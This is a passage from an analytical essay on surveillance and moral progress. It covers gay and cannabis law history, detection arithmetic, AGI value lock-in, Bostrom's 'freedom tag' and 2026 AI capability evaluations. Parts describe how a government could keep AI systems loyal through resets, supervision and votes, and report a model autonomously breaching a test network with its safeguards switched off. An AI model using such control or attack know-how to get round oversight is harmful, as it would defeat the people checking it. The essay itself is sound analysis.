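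Anthropic's refusal alone could not have settled the matter. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance, and after public criticism it added wording that covered commercially purchased data. Such terms bind only one supplier and one customer, who can renegotiate them without telling the public. Congress could set a rule for every agency and every model by requiring a warrant for purchased data. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it.

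## Same-sex relationships and cannabis: moral change that began as undetected crime

Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013. Until 2001 its sodomy law had made gay sex a crime, so some of the couples who married had spent part of their lives together as criminals. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013), argued that the reform depended on people like them. Voters could hardly have decided to allow same-sex marriage, he wrote, if nobody had ever seen or taken part in a same-sex relationship. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

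1. Some laws now in force forbid conduct that ought to be legal.
2. People discover this partly from those who break the law, by joining them or by knowing them.
3. Perfect enforcement would stop lawbreakers before anyone could learn from them.
4. Perfect enforcement would therefore preserve some bad laws that people would otherwise repeal.

Marlinspike did not think free speech could bring about the same moral change, because he believed that living differently changes what people want in a way that hearing about it does not.

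In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Jonathon Penney, the legal scholar who counted visits to Wikipedia, apply the argument to AI. They say that same-sex relationships and cannabis were once illegal and that most people considered them immoral. Opinion softened first, and the law eventually followed. Schneier and Penney expect AI systems to detect offences as they happen and fine the offender at once. They also expect fear of being watched to stop many people from experimenting, which would make social progress "impossible". Their premises don't support a claim that strong, because people learn only partly from lawbreakers.

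The argument is also about enforcement more than monitoring. If a state detected every offence but never punished anyone, people would still be free to set an example. So the historical evidence has to show whether gay people and cannabis users needed to avoid detection or only punishment.

### A Texas law that police rarely used

Texas outlawed sodomy in 1860, with a penalty of five to fifteen years in prison. For more than a century the law applied to sex between men and women as well as between men. In 1973 legislators legalised oral and anal sex for opposite-sex couples but kept both illegal for same-sex couples, with a maximum fine of $200. They also legalised adultery and bestiality that year. In 1975 the state house rejected a bill to repeal the same-sex ban by 117 votes to 14.

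Dale Carpenter's *The Unknown Past of Lawrence v. Texas* (2004) found that Texas almost never enforced its sodomy law against people in their own homes. There were probably occasional cases that the people involved kept quiet out of shame. The US Supreme Court's *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) describes a similar pattern across the country. Most sodomy prosecutions in the nineteenth century involved force, children or animals. Courts of that period treated a consenting partner as an accomplice, so they would not convict a man on the partner's word, and there was rarely another witness.

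So Texas legislators knew that gay people existed, voted to keep them criminals, and mostly left them alone. But this tolerance depended on the police not knowing who was breaking the law. With perfect detection, few gay couples could have built a life together. Before 1973, each partner could have gone to prison for at least two years. After 1973, if they had sex once a week, each could have owed $10,400 a year in fines.

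Gay bars were much less private than homes, and police often raided them. People kept meeting in places the police knew about because a raid was never certain. In 1969, a raid on the Stonewall Inn in New York set off the riots that helped launch the modern gay rights movement.

Research on gay men also depended on their going undetected. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a comparison of 30 gay and 30 straight men in California, where sodomy was a felony. Experts who read the results of their psychological tests could not tell which men were gay. Her work helped persuade the American Psychiatric Association to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973. Hooker found volunteers through the Mattachine Society, a gay organisation that had begun in secret, and promised them confidentiality. Earlier researchers had mostly studied prisoners and psychiatric patients,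 and Hooker would have had to do the same if California had enforced its sodomy law perfectly.

### How an arrest ended the law

The court cases that finally settled whether states could outlaw gay sex began with police catching people. In 1982 an Atlanta officer saw Michael Hardwick having sex with another man in Hardwick's bedroom. Georgia did not prosecute, but Hardwick sued to overturn the state's sodomy law and lost in the Supreme Court in 1986.

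In September 1998 someone called the police about a man with a gun in a Houston apartment. Sheriff's deputies found no gunman, but reported seeing John Lawrence and Tyron Garner having sex. They jailed both men overnight, and a court later fined each $200. Carpenter doubts that the deputies saw the men having sex. According to Garrow's review of Carpenter's later book *Flagrant Conduct*, Lawrence said in 2011 that he and Garner had not been.

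The case could easily have ended there. Carpenter credits a judge's clerk and a local activist, Lane Lewis, with turning the arrest into a test case. Lewis persuaded Lawrence to fight and faxed the arrest report to a gay lawyer, who alerted a national gay rights group. In 2003 the US Supreme Court ruled for the two men and overturned its 1986 decision. Among its reasons, it noted that the number of states with sodomy laws had fallen from 25 to 13 since the earlier case, and that even those states tended not to enforce them against consenting adults in private.

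The reform therefore needed some people to be caught. A law that nobody enforces is hard to challenge, because courts usually require a challenger whom the law has harmed. Prosecution in Texas gave Lawrence and Garner grounds to challenge the law, and the penalty was small enough for them to take the risk. By then, decades of mostly undetected relationships had produced the activists, lawyers and changed opinions that made it possible to win.

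### Cannabis and the arithmetic of detection

Cannabis users were caught much more often. The FBI counted about 870,000 cannabis arrests in 2007, and a federal survey found that about 25 million Americans used the drug that year. That is roughly 3.5 arrests for every 100 users. Five years later, voters in Colorado and Washington legalised cannabis.

A simple model helps explain how a practice can survive so many arrests. Suppose fifty people break an unjust law for ten years, and each has an independent probability *p* of being detected each year. That makes 500 chances of detection, so the probability that nobody is detected is (1 − *p*)^500. Each person escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)^10, so on average 50(1 − *p*)^10 people are never detected.

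| Yearly chance of detection | Chance that all fifty escape | Members who escape, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95% | almost 50 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 45 |
| 3.5% | about 1 in 50 million | 35 |
| 50% | practically zero | 0.05 |

At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the group is almost certain to have someone caught, but about nine members in ten are never found out. Cannabis users faced a risk of roughly 3.5 percent, and their movement still succeeded. A movement needs enough members to avoid detection for long enough to influence others. AI would threaten that if it made detection so likely that hardly anyone could avoid it for that long, as in the bottom row.

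The assumption of independence matters because the same individual risk can give opposite results depending on how people are connected. If the police always find either the whole group or nobody, then at a yearly risk of 1 percent there is a 90 percent chance that all fifty are still free after ten years. But if the police find members separately and each arrest exposes the rest, perhaps because officers read the first suspect's messages, the chance that anyone is still free is only 0.7 percent.

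The model also leaves out later detection. A government that keeps recordings can search them again with better software, and may find offences it missed in 2026. The risk of being caught is also rarely equal. The American Civil Liberties Union found that in 2010 Black Americans were nearly four times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for cannabis, though the two groups used it at similar rates. An average of 3.5 percent therefore overstates the danger for many of the people best placed to argue for reform.

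### Whether exposure would improve the law

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* (2026), an essay by a gay American, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. When the author was a child, most gay people hid. Acceptance grew partly because they stopped hiding and others found out how many of their acquaintances were gay. The essay predicts that AI will expose much more of what people now conceal, and describes three ways a society can respond: accept what it learns, purge the people it has identified, or pretend not to know. It recommends becoming comfortable with harmless deviance and bringing criminal law into line with what people actually do. For example, if everyone drives 20 miles an hour above the speed limit, the limit should change before cameras track every car.

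Schneier had already accepted part of this in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018), where he wrote that public visibility eventually defeated prejudice against gay people, but that they first needed privacy to experiment, form communities and organise. The order seems to have mattered. Gay people who came out in the 1990s usually chose when and to whom. In the 1950s, when exposure mostly led to purges, the US government looked for gay employees and dismissed thousands. AI monitoring would expose people whatever the state of public opinion.

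Several legal scholars have nonetheless expected thorough enforcement to improve the law. Jane Bambauer argued that legislators would revisit an irrational law if a senator's daughter were as likely to be caught as anyone else. Eugene Volokh made a similar point about speed cameras, arguing that drivers will complain to the city if it fines enough of them.

In *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* (2016), Richard Re tests this idea through a fictional speech about "the Watcher", a machine that reports almost every crime and publishes the results. At first it covers only murder, rape, terrorism and similar crimes. Then some fraudsters escape with people's savings, and the public asks why the machine did not stop them. People accused of minor offences also want it to prove their innocence, and within months it covers nearly everything.

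The Watcher finds far more offenders than the prisons can hold, which should encourage reform. But publishing their names shames them, and people with a public record of drug use can't lobby effectively to legalise drugs. Wealthy offenders seek mercy for themselves rather than a change in the law. As people become afraid to offend, crime falls until the state can punish most offenders, and the pressure for reform disappears.

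In Re's story, legislators then start banning things they could never have policed before, and some propose penalties for being late to meetings or failing to brush one's teeth. Schneier expects something similar, because people who have to see conduct they dislike may demand a law against it. The Supreme Court in Re's story eventually limits the Watcher to enforcing laws that serve a substantial public interest, and juries begin to acquit people they know are guilty.

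The story helps show when exposure would lead to reform, though it is not evidence, and Re says he is only tracing pressures that could push in these directions. Volokh's prediction is plausible for speeding drivers, who are numerous, influential and not very ashamed. Gay Texans in 1975 were a minority who risked their jobs by identifying themselves, and the house had just voted overwhelmingly to keep them criminals. Exposing them all would have told legislators who they were without giving them an obvious reason to change the law.

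Re also considers whether a government could leave room for lawbreaking by deliberately detecting only one crime in three, but he doubts that anyone could justify such random enforcement to victims. The fictional Court's solution is more practical because it ranks offences by importance and reserves the strongest surveillance for the serious ones. Judges would still have to decide which laws are trivial, and in 1986 five of the nine Supreme Court justices thought that Georgia could punish gay sex.

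### Reform through argument and example

Some reforms owed much less to lawbreakers. In 1955 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, recommended that states stop punishing private sex between consenting adults. Illinois did so in 1961, eight years before Stonewall, and gay activists had little to do with it. An official committee in Britain made a similar recommendation in 1957, and Parliament followed it for England and Wales ten years later.

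Even these debates drew on lawbreakers' own accounts. Peter Wildeblood, a journalist who had gone to prison for homosexual offences, gave evidence to the British committee. In 1948 the biologist Alfred Kinsey reported, from confidential interviews, that more than a third of American men had had some sexual experience with another man. His sample was not representative and the figure was probably too high, but it persuaded many readers that the law caught at most a tiny fraction of offenders.

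Alcohol is a weaker example for Marlinspike's side than it appears. Schneier suggests that modern surveillance might have made Prohibition permanent, and it would certainly have closed more illegal bars. But Prohibition lasted only from 1920 to 1933, so most adults who voted on its repeal remembered legal drinking and did not need lawbreakers to show them what it was like. Marlinspike's argument applies best to conduct that has been illegal everywhere for longer than anyone can remember.

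When one place changes its law, people elsewhere can watch the results. Dutch authorities have openly tolerated the sale of small amounts of cannabis since the 1970s, and California allowed medical use in 1996. In *Lawrence*, the Supreme Court cited the European Court of Human Rights, which had already rejected laws against gay sex. These changes required governments that were free to disagree and did not help each other enforce their laws, but they did not require secrecy. The Texas sheriff who searched cameras in other states for a woman after an abortion shows how shared surveillance can weaken that independence.

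### What else privacy has protected

In 1868 the Supreme Court of North Carolina upheld the acquittal of a man who had whipped his wife. The judges declined to intervene in minor violence at home because they thought "raising the curtain upon domestic privacy" would do greater harm. American police continued to treat much domestic violence as a family matter for another century, and no state criminalized marital rape in all circumstances until the 1970s.

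In these cases, moral progress meant that the state looked into homes more often and punished what it had tolerated. Re's fictional speaker says more generally that violent people create "a million little tyrannies" that a government could end if it saw them. Marlinspike's argument does not resolve this problem, because undetected lawbreaking, which can discredit a cruel law, can just as easily allow cruelty to continue.

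Consent helps to separate the two. The US Supreme Court stressed that *Lawrence* did not involve minors, coercion or people who might be injured. Two consenting adults have no reason to call the police, so the state can enforce a law against them only by watching or by chance. A victim of violence does have a reason to call, and she may need a phone, a shelter and an officer who believes her more than surveillance of her home. But some victims are too young or too frightened to ask for help, and a general right to be left alone at home puts them in more danger. Requiring teachers and doctors to report signs of abuse reduces that danger without the state having to watch every family.

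The distinction leaves some hard cases. Cannabis users consent, but if they become addicted, their children may suffer, and people still disagree about whether that justifies a ban. Even so, the case for leaving private conduct unmonitored is much stronger where everyone involved is a willing adult than where someone may be getting hurt.

### Rules that could last for millions of years

A law against gay sex that survives an extra fifty years does great harm, but people can still repeal it. Some researchers worry about lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody could ever change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) say that a feature of the future becomes locked in when it goes from being uncertain to having only a few likely outcomes. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would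 make it possible to lock in almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not estimate how likely this is.

The first step is to preserve the values. A written constitution becomes ambiguous as the world changes, but a government could store an AI system that represents what its founders wanted and consult it about new problems. Keeping several copies protects the stored system from errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority will be corrupted about 0.03 percent of the time, compared with about 0.001 percent for five copies. Storing the copies far apart makes it less likely that one disaster will damage them all.

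The government's AI systems must also stay loyal while they learn. The government could regularly reset them to a tested state, have other systems supervise them, and take a majority vote on important decisions. If certain ideas tended to change a system's values, a sufficiently cautious government could stop anyone from exploring them. Finnveden and his co-authors are somewhat less sure of this step than of the others. They know of no credible objection, but they can't show that they have ruled out every way the systems' values might drift.

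Finally, the government has to survive its enemies. Past regimes fell to foreign armies, rebellions, coups, and new technologies that favoured different values. Others changed when their leaders aged and died. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI soldiers would not join a coup, and an AI ruler would not grow old. The government could also afford to watch everyone. Computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, or roughly $88,000 a year for continuous monitoring. Computing prices had been falling between sixfold and three-hundredfold each decade, which would reduce the yearly cost to between about $300 and $15,000 in ten years.

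In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered a totalitarian government that rules the world and never falls. In extracts published on Econlib (2005), he argued that such regimes depend above all on finding loyal successors. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let future leaders learn about them or fall behind, and some of those leaders lose faith. The Soviet Union and China both became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. But *AGI and Lock-in* cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that ending ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only about four years, so other threats to that rule may matter more than Caplan thought.

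Caplan gave a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, according to Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Both numbers are guesses, and the two sources define the outcome differently.

### Whether unmonitored spaces could prevent lock-in

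Once a government had this much power, private spaces would probably not threaten it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might have little reason to care what else they said or did. Kings in Southeast Asia had to worry about farmers fleeing, because they needed the farmers' grain and labour. A ruler whose AI systems grow the food and guard the palace loses almost nothing when a citizen leaves or protests. In the model of exit and voice, the value of her staying, *L*, falls close to zero, so the state never has to give way.

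People under such a government might have considerable privacy and still be unable to change the law. They could live in forbidden ways and persuade all their neighbours that the law was wrong, but a ruler who did not need their support might never agree. Their unmonitored spaces would also last only as long as the ruler allowed them.

Privacy matters more before anyone has that much power, while rulers still depend on soldiers, officials and voters who can refuse to cooperate. 80,000 Hours warns that surveillance could make resistance impossible to organise, and people who want to stop a dictator need to be able to plan in private. A small group preparing to seize power with AI would also benefit from secrecy, so the case for private citizens' privacy does not extend to whoever controls the most powerful AI systems.

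A democracy could also make itself extremely durable without making its laws permanent. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that it might be good to build institutions that resist all change except through a few approved processes, such as voting and moral reflection. Marlinspike's argument would matter a great deal if those institutions also enforced every law perfectly, because citizens could keep the vote but gradually lose the experience that might lead them to vote differently.

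Caplan argued that the best protection against permanent tyranny is a world with many independent states, because people in each one can see from the others that life could be different. He therefore warned that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes may help create something worse.

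## Bostrom's surveillance tag: the case for monitoring everyone

Caplan warned against accepting a world government as protection from catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom describes conditions under which people might need one, and might also need to let governments watch everyone all the time.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or ones with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks it has avoided drawing a black ball so far by luck.

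### If nuclear bombs were easy to make

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. He expects some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, because of delusions, or just to see what would happen.

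Bostrom generalises from this example to the vulnerable world hypothesis: if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

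Easy nuclear bombs are an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still qualify. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but a single team could devastate civilisation if it could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after one release.

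Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that come from states with strong reasons to attack first, or from millions of people who each add a little to a problem like climate change. Monitoring individuals helps much less with these, because in the first case the danger comes from governments, and in the second it builds up slowly enough for officials to penalise polluters afterwards.

### Why Bostrom finds weaker measures insufficient

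Szilard would have struggled to keep the easy bomb secret. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed physics departments, but students would have wondered what it was hiding, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Secrets also become harder to keep as more people learn them. If 500 scientists knew a secret and each had only a 1 percent chance of revealing it, it would almost certainly come out.

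Restricting materials works for real nuclear weapons because plutonium and enriched uranium are rare. It would not work for glass, metal and batteries, which are in every home. Deterrence works on people who fear punishment, but some attackers expect to die or don't care if the police catch them.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Suppose it lets one person kill between a million people and all 8 billion, a range of about 3.9 factors of ten, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of attackers matters only if the number each could kill falls within a particular twofold band of that range. That band covers 0.3 of a factor of ten, so the risk falls by 0.3/3.9, or about 8 percent.

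Bostrom also rejects stopping all technological development, which he thinks would be impossible, and catastrophic if it succeeded. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but if defence stays harder than attack, this may only delay a catastrophe.

These arguments show that no weaker measure protects against every possible black ball, but not that weaker measures fail against dangers people can already foresee. Bostrom accepts this and suggests that governments might start with partial measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories. He proposes intercepting people as they prepare an attack because he wants a method that would also work against a technology nobody has thought of.

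### The freedom tag

To show what such policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. He chose the Orwellian name on purpose. The tag's cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer to explain or to show a better view. The officer can also send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Encrypting messages would not keep them private, because the cameras would record the screen.

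The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for signs of abuse. In his notes, Bostrom suggests that a hundred randomly chosen citizens could watch each suspicious clip, with the authorities seeing it only if at least ten thought it needed investigating. He also suggests that only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" could be required to wear the tag.

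Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output. For 8 billion people, that would be $1.12 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate of the tag's current cost. Patel estimated that American cameras would cost $315 each per year at one frame every ten seconds. A tag with four cameras, each recording a frame every second, would cost forty times as much, or $12,600 a year. If prices fell tenfold a year, as Patel assumes, that cost would drop to $126 after two years, excluding the tags themselves, the sound and the officers' pay.

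Bostrom thinks that the system, at $140, would probably save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. But his main argument supports only the ability to stop acts that almost everyone condemns. The savings depend on also using the tag for ordinary law enforcement, and using it to enforce every law would have caught nearly every gay couple in Texas when gay sex was illegal there.

He also argues against waiting for clear evidence of a black ball. The system would take years to build, but within days of a laboratory result, someone could publish a way to turn it into a weapon. One response would be to build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests reducing that risk through structured transparency, technical and institutional designs that let an overseer learn one permitted fact and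 nothing else. Several independent parties would also have to agree before the system could operate. He sees no fundamental barrier to this but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice.

Bostrom offers this as one consideration in favour of more surveillance. He says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance, because he considers them well known, and he does not conclude whether the benefits outweigh them. The strength of the argument depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, which he does not estimate.

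### How many people an exemption leaves unwatched

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He gives no data for this. Even one in a million would be 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion.

If a government exempted a random 1 percent of people from monitoring, about 80 of the 8,000 would go unwatched. The table shows the number for smaller exemptions.

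| Share of people exempt | Number exempt | Dangerous people exempt, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 80 | practically certain |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 0.08 | 8% |

How much this matters depends on the weapon. If each of the 80 killed a million people, 80 million would die, about as many as in the Second World War but far fewer than Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is 15 percent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people. But if one attacker could kill billions, exempting even 80,000 people would carry an 8 percent risk of catastrophe.

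An unmonitored space that anyone can use is much more dangerous than a random exemption from monitoring, because people planning an attack have the strongest reason to use it, and all 8,000 of them might. Most of the unmonitored spaces that people value, such as homes and private conversations, are available to anyone. Random exemptions, however, would rarely go to the people who most needed privacy.

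An unmonitored space can still be safe if it lacks something an attack requires, such as time or equipment. An hour of privacy a day adds up to 365 hours a year, which is plenty for a weapon that takes a weekend to build, but a project that needs 2,000 hours would take five and a half years. If an attack requires a laboratory or a rare material, a government can monitor those and leave conversations at home alone. Bostrom's argument against exemptions is strongest when one person can quickly do immense harm with ordinary household goods.

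### False alarms and missed attackers

If the tag's software flagged 99 percent of dangerous people and 0.1 percent of everyone else, it would flag 7,920 of the 8,000 dangerous people and about 8 million harmless ones. Only about one in a thousand flagged people would be dangerous.

Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even that standard would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 percent, a tenth of the rate in this example. Officers could instead review the flagged recordings. If they cleared 99 percent of the innocent people and 1 percent of the plotters, about 80,000 innocent people and 7,841 plotters would remain. These figures assume the officers don't repeat the software's mistakes, but they may well draw the same wrong conclusion from unfamiliar chemistry equipment.

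The calculation also assumes that the software judges each person only once. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of people every day, it would produce about 2.9 billion false alarms a year. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 167,000 officers working eight hours every day. Under the citizen-review version, showing each of the 8 million daily clips to a hundred viewers would require everyone on Earth to watch a stranger's recording about once every ten days. The ten-vote threshold works only if viewers rarely make mistakes. About 3 percent of innocent clips would reach the authorities if each viewer had a 5 percent chance of wrongly voting to investigate, and more than half would if that chance were 10 percent.

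AI companies already face a milder form of this problem. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass questions on some risky subjects to a weaker model. A biologist whom these safeguards flag by mistake gets a worse answer, whereas the tag might send the police to her home. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards activated in less than 5 percent of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. By August it had cut the number of biology requests they blocked by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

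The tag's software would also miss 80 dangerous people, as many as a random exemption of 1 percent would leave unwatched. If one attacker could kill billions, the system would have to catch all 8,000 dangerous people. To have a 95 percent chance of catching them all, its chance of missing each one could be no more than about 1 in 156,000. Universal monitoring would therefore help most against weapons that destroy one city at a time, because stopping most attackers would save most of the cities.

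### Whether individuals are becoming more dangerous

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper. He doubted that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and said he had yet to see data showing such a trend. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage small groups can do and found none. Kelly's claim is doubtful, since a co-pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015 killed 149 other people. But Hanson was right to ask for evidence, because Bostrom's urn is a metaphor and not evidence of a trend.

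But past trends can't rule out a sudden discovery. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. A few decades before Hiroshima, hardly anyone could have suspected that bringing two pieces of metal together might destroy a city. Nielsen, a physicist, thinks many disagreements about catastrophic risk depend on whether there are cheap, simple "recipes for ruin" to discover. He had long assumed there were not, but now takes the possibility seriously.

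Hanson also objected to leaving out the downsides of stronger government. Researchers have written a great deal about them, but he argued that if Bostrom can look for unfamiliar benefits in the far future, others should look for unfamiliar costs there too. He compared this with the legal saying that extreme cases make bad law, since an unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent is hard to weigh against one that it would cause.

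### Whether defences could arrive in time

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that new technology can also make old dangers harmless. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could stop a bioterrorist without anyone watching laboratories. He favours faster progress because it shortens the time between a weapon and the defence against it.

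For example, suppose a defence arrives ten years after the weapon, and each year in between carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. The chance of getting through the gap is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. If all discoveries came twice as fast, the gap would last five years and the chance would rise to 59 percent. But a vaccine also has to reach people, and factories and clinics may not speed up as much as laboratories. Tabarrok assumes that every dangerous technology has a defence, but if one does not, faster progress only brings the danger sooner.

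He also points out that bans mainly restrict people who obey them. If governments ban a cheaper way to enrich uranium, power companies will comply and North Korea may not. This weakens the case for banning research but does little to weaken the case for a system that could catch those who ignored the ban. Tabarrok's better argument against Bostrom's system is that the people running it would themselves be dangerous.

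### Abuse by the people who run the system

Tabarrok notes that states were responsible for the human acts that came closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Khmer Rouge, for instance, caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world government that had to keep power to prevent catastrophe would have reason to crush dissent, hold back technologies that might strengthen its rivals, and develop the most dangerous weapons itself. None of this is inevitable, but nothing in Bostrom's system ensures that a government with the power to prevent catastrophe would use it for that purpose.

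If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens unmonitored, including a state whose constitution protects privacy. Requiring the tag everywhere would therefore leave no independent countries that people could flee to or learn from. If the government then became tyrannical, that tyranny could become locked in.

More ordinary abuse is likely too. Voters may accept the tag to prevent mass murder, but later officials will find other uses for it, as the Texas sheriff's office in the abortion case did with plate readers. Supervisors who can stop an officer from spying on a former partner are less likely to stop a search that the government has ordered and the law allows.

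Repression could also make the original problem worse. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises some of the people who later want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese novel, so this is a hypothesis. If universal monitoring doubled the apocalyptic residual to 16,000 people, a detector that caught 99 percent of them would miss 160 instead of 80. Ćirković would rather reduce totalitarianism and map future technologies so that researchers know which ones to avoid.

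Nielsen is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's system, but he asks whether a better one is possible. He proposes working on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. He is encouraged that Apple, Google and the NSA seem to have done much less harm than he would have expected, given how much they know. He is also encouraged that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because he thinks this means better designs remain largely unexplored. But Apple cannot arrest anyone, and courts and elections restrain the NSA, so their record is weak evidence of what a government would do with similar data after it had escaped those restraints.

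### How close such dangers are in 2026

No public evidence shows that a person acting alone could kill millions of people today. There is stronger evidence that AI can supply skills an attacker lacks, especially for hacking.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Those with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a 2.6-fold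 improvement.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The participants had an equipped laboratory, which most attackers would lack, but no human teacher. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones can provide more information.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In a September *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the first threshold but not the second.

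In November Anthropic concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the second threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but doubts that such tests will reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

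Progress in hacking is clearer. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes testing OpenAI's models on a simulated company network. The network's designers had reviewed its security and planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the fastest attempt at about $50. But the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Before Astra's release, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which covers models that can attack many well-defended real systems without human help.

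A cheap attack on a company network would do far less harm than the death of 15 percent of humanity. But hacking is closer than biology to Bostrom's example of glass and batteries, because an attacker needs only a computer and a capable model. Watching the attacker's living room would reveal little more than someone typing. The company that runs the model can intervene more effectively. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic already gives the public a version with stronger safeguards and requires organisations to apply for the less restricted one. That protection disappears if someone steals the model or releases it for anyone to run.

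If Mowshowitz is right that tests may give no warning, Bostrom has a point about acting early, but governments can do that without putting a camera on everyone. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials and a laboratory, and a government can start monitoring those much sooner than it could build a reliable tag for 8 billion people.

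## DNA orders and AI chips: monitoring dangerous inputs and leaving the rest alone

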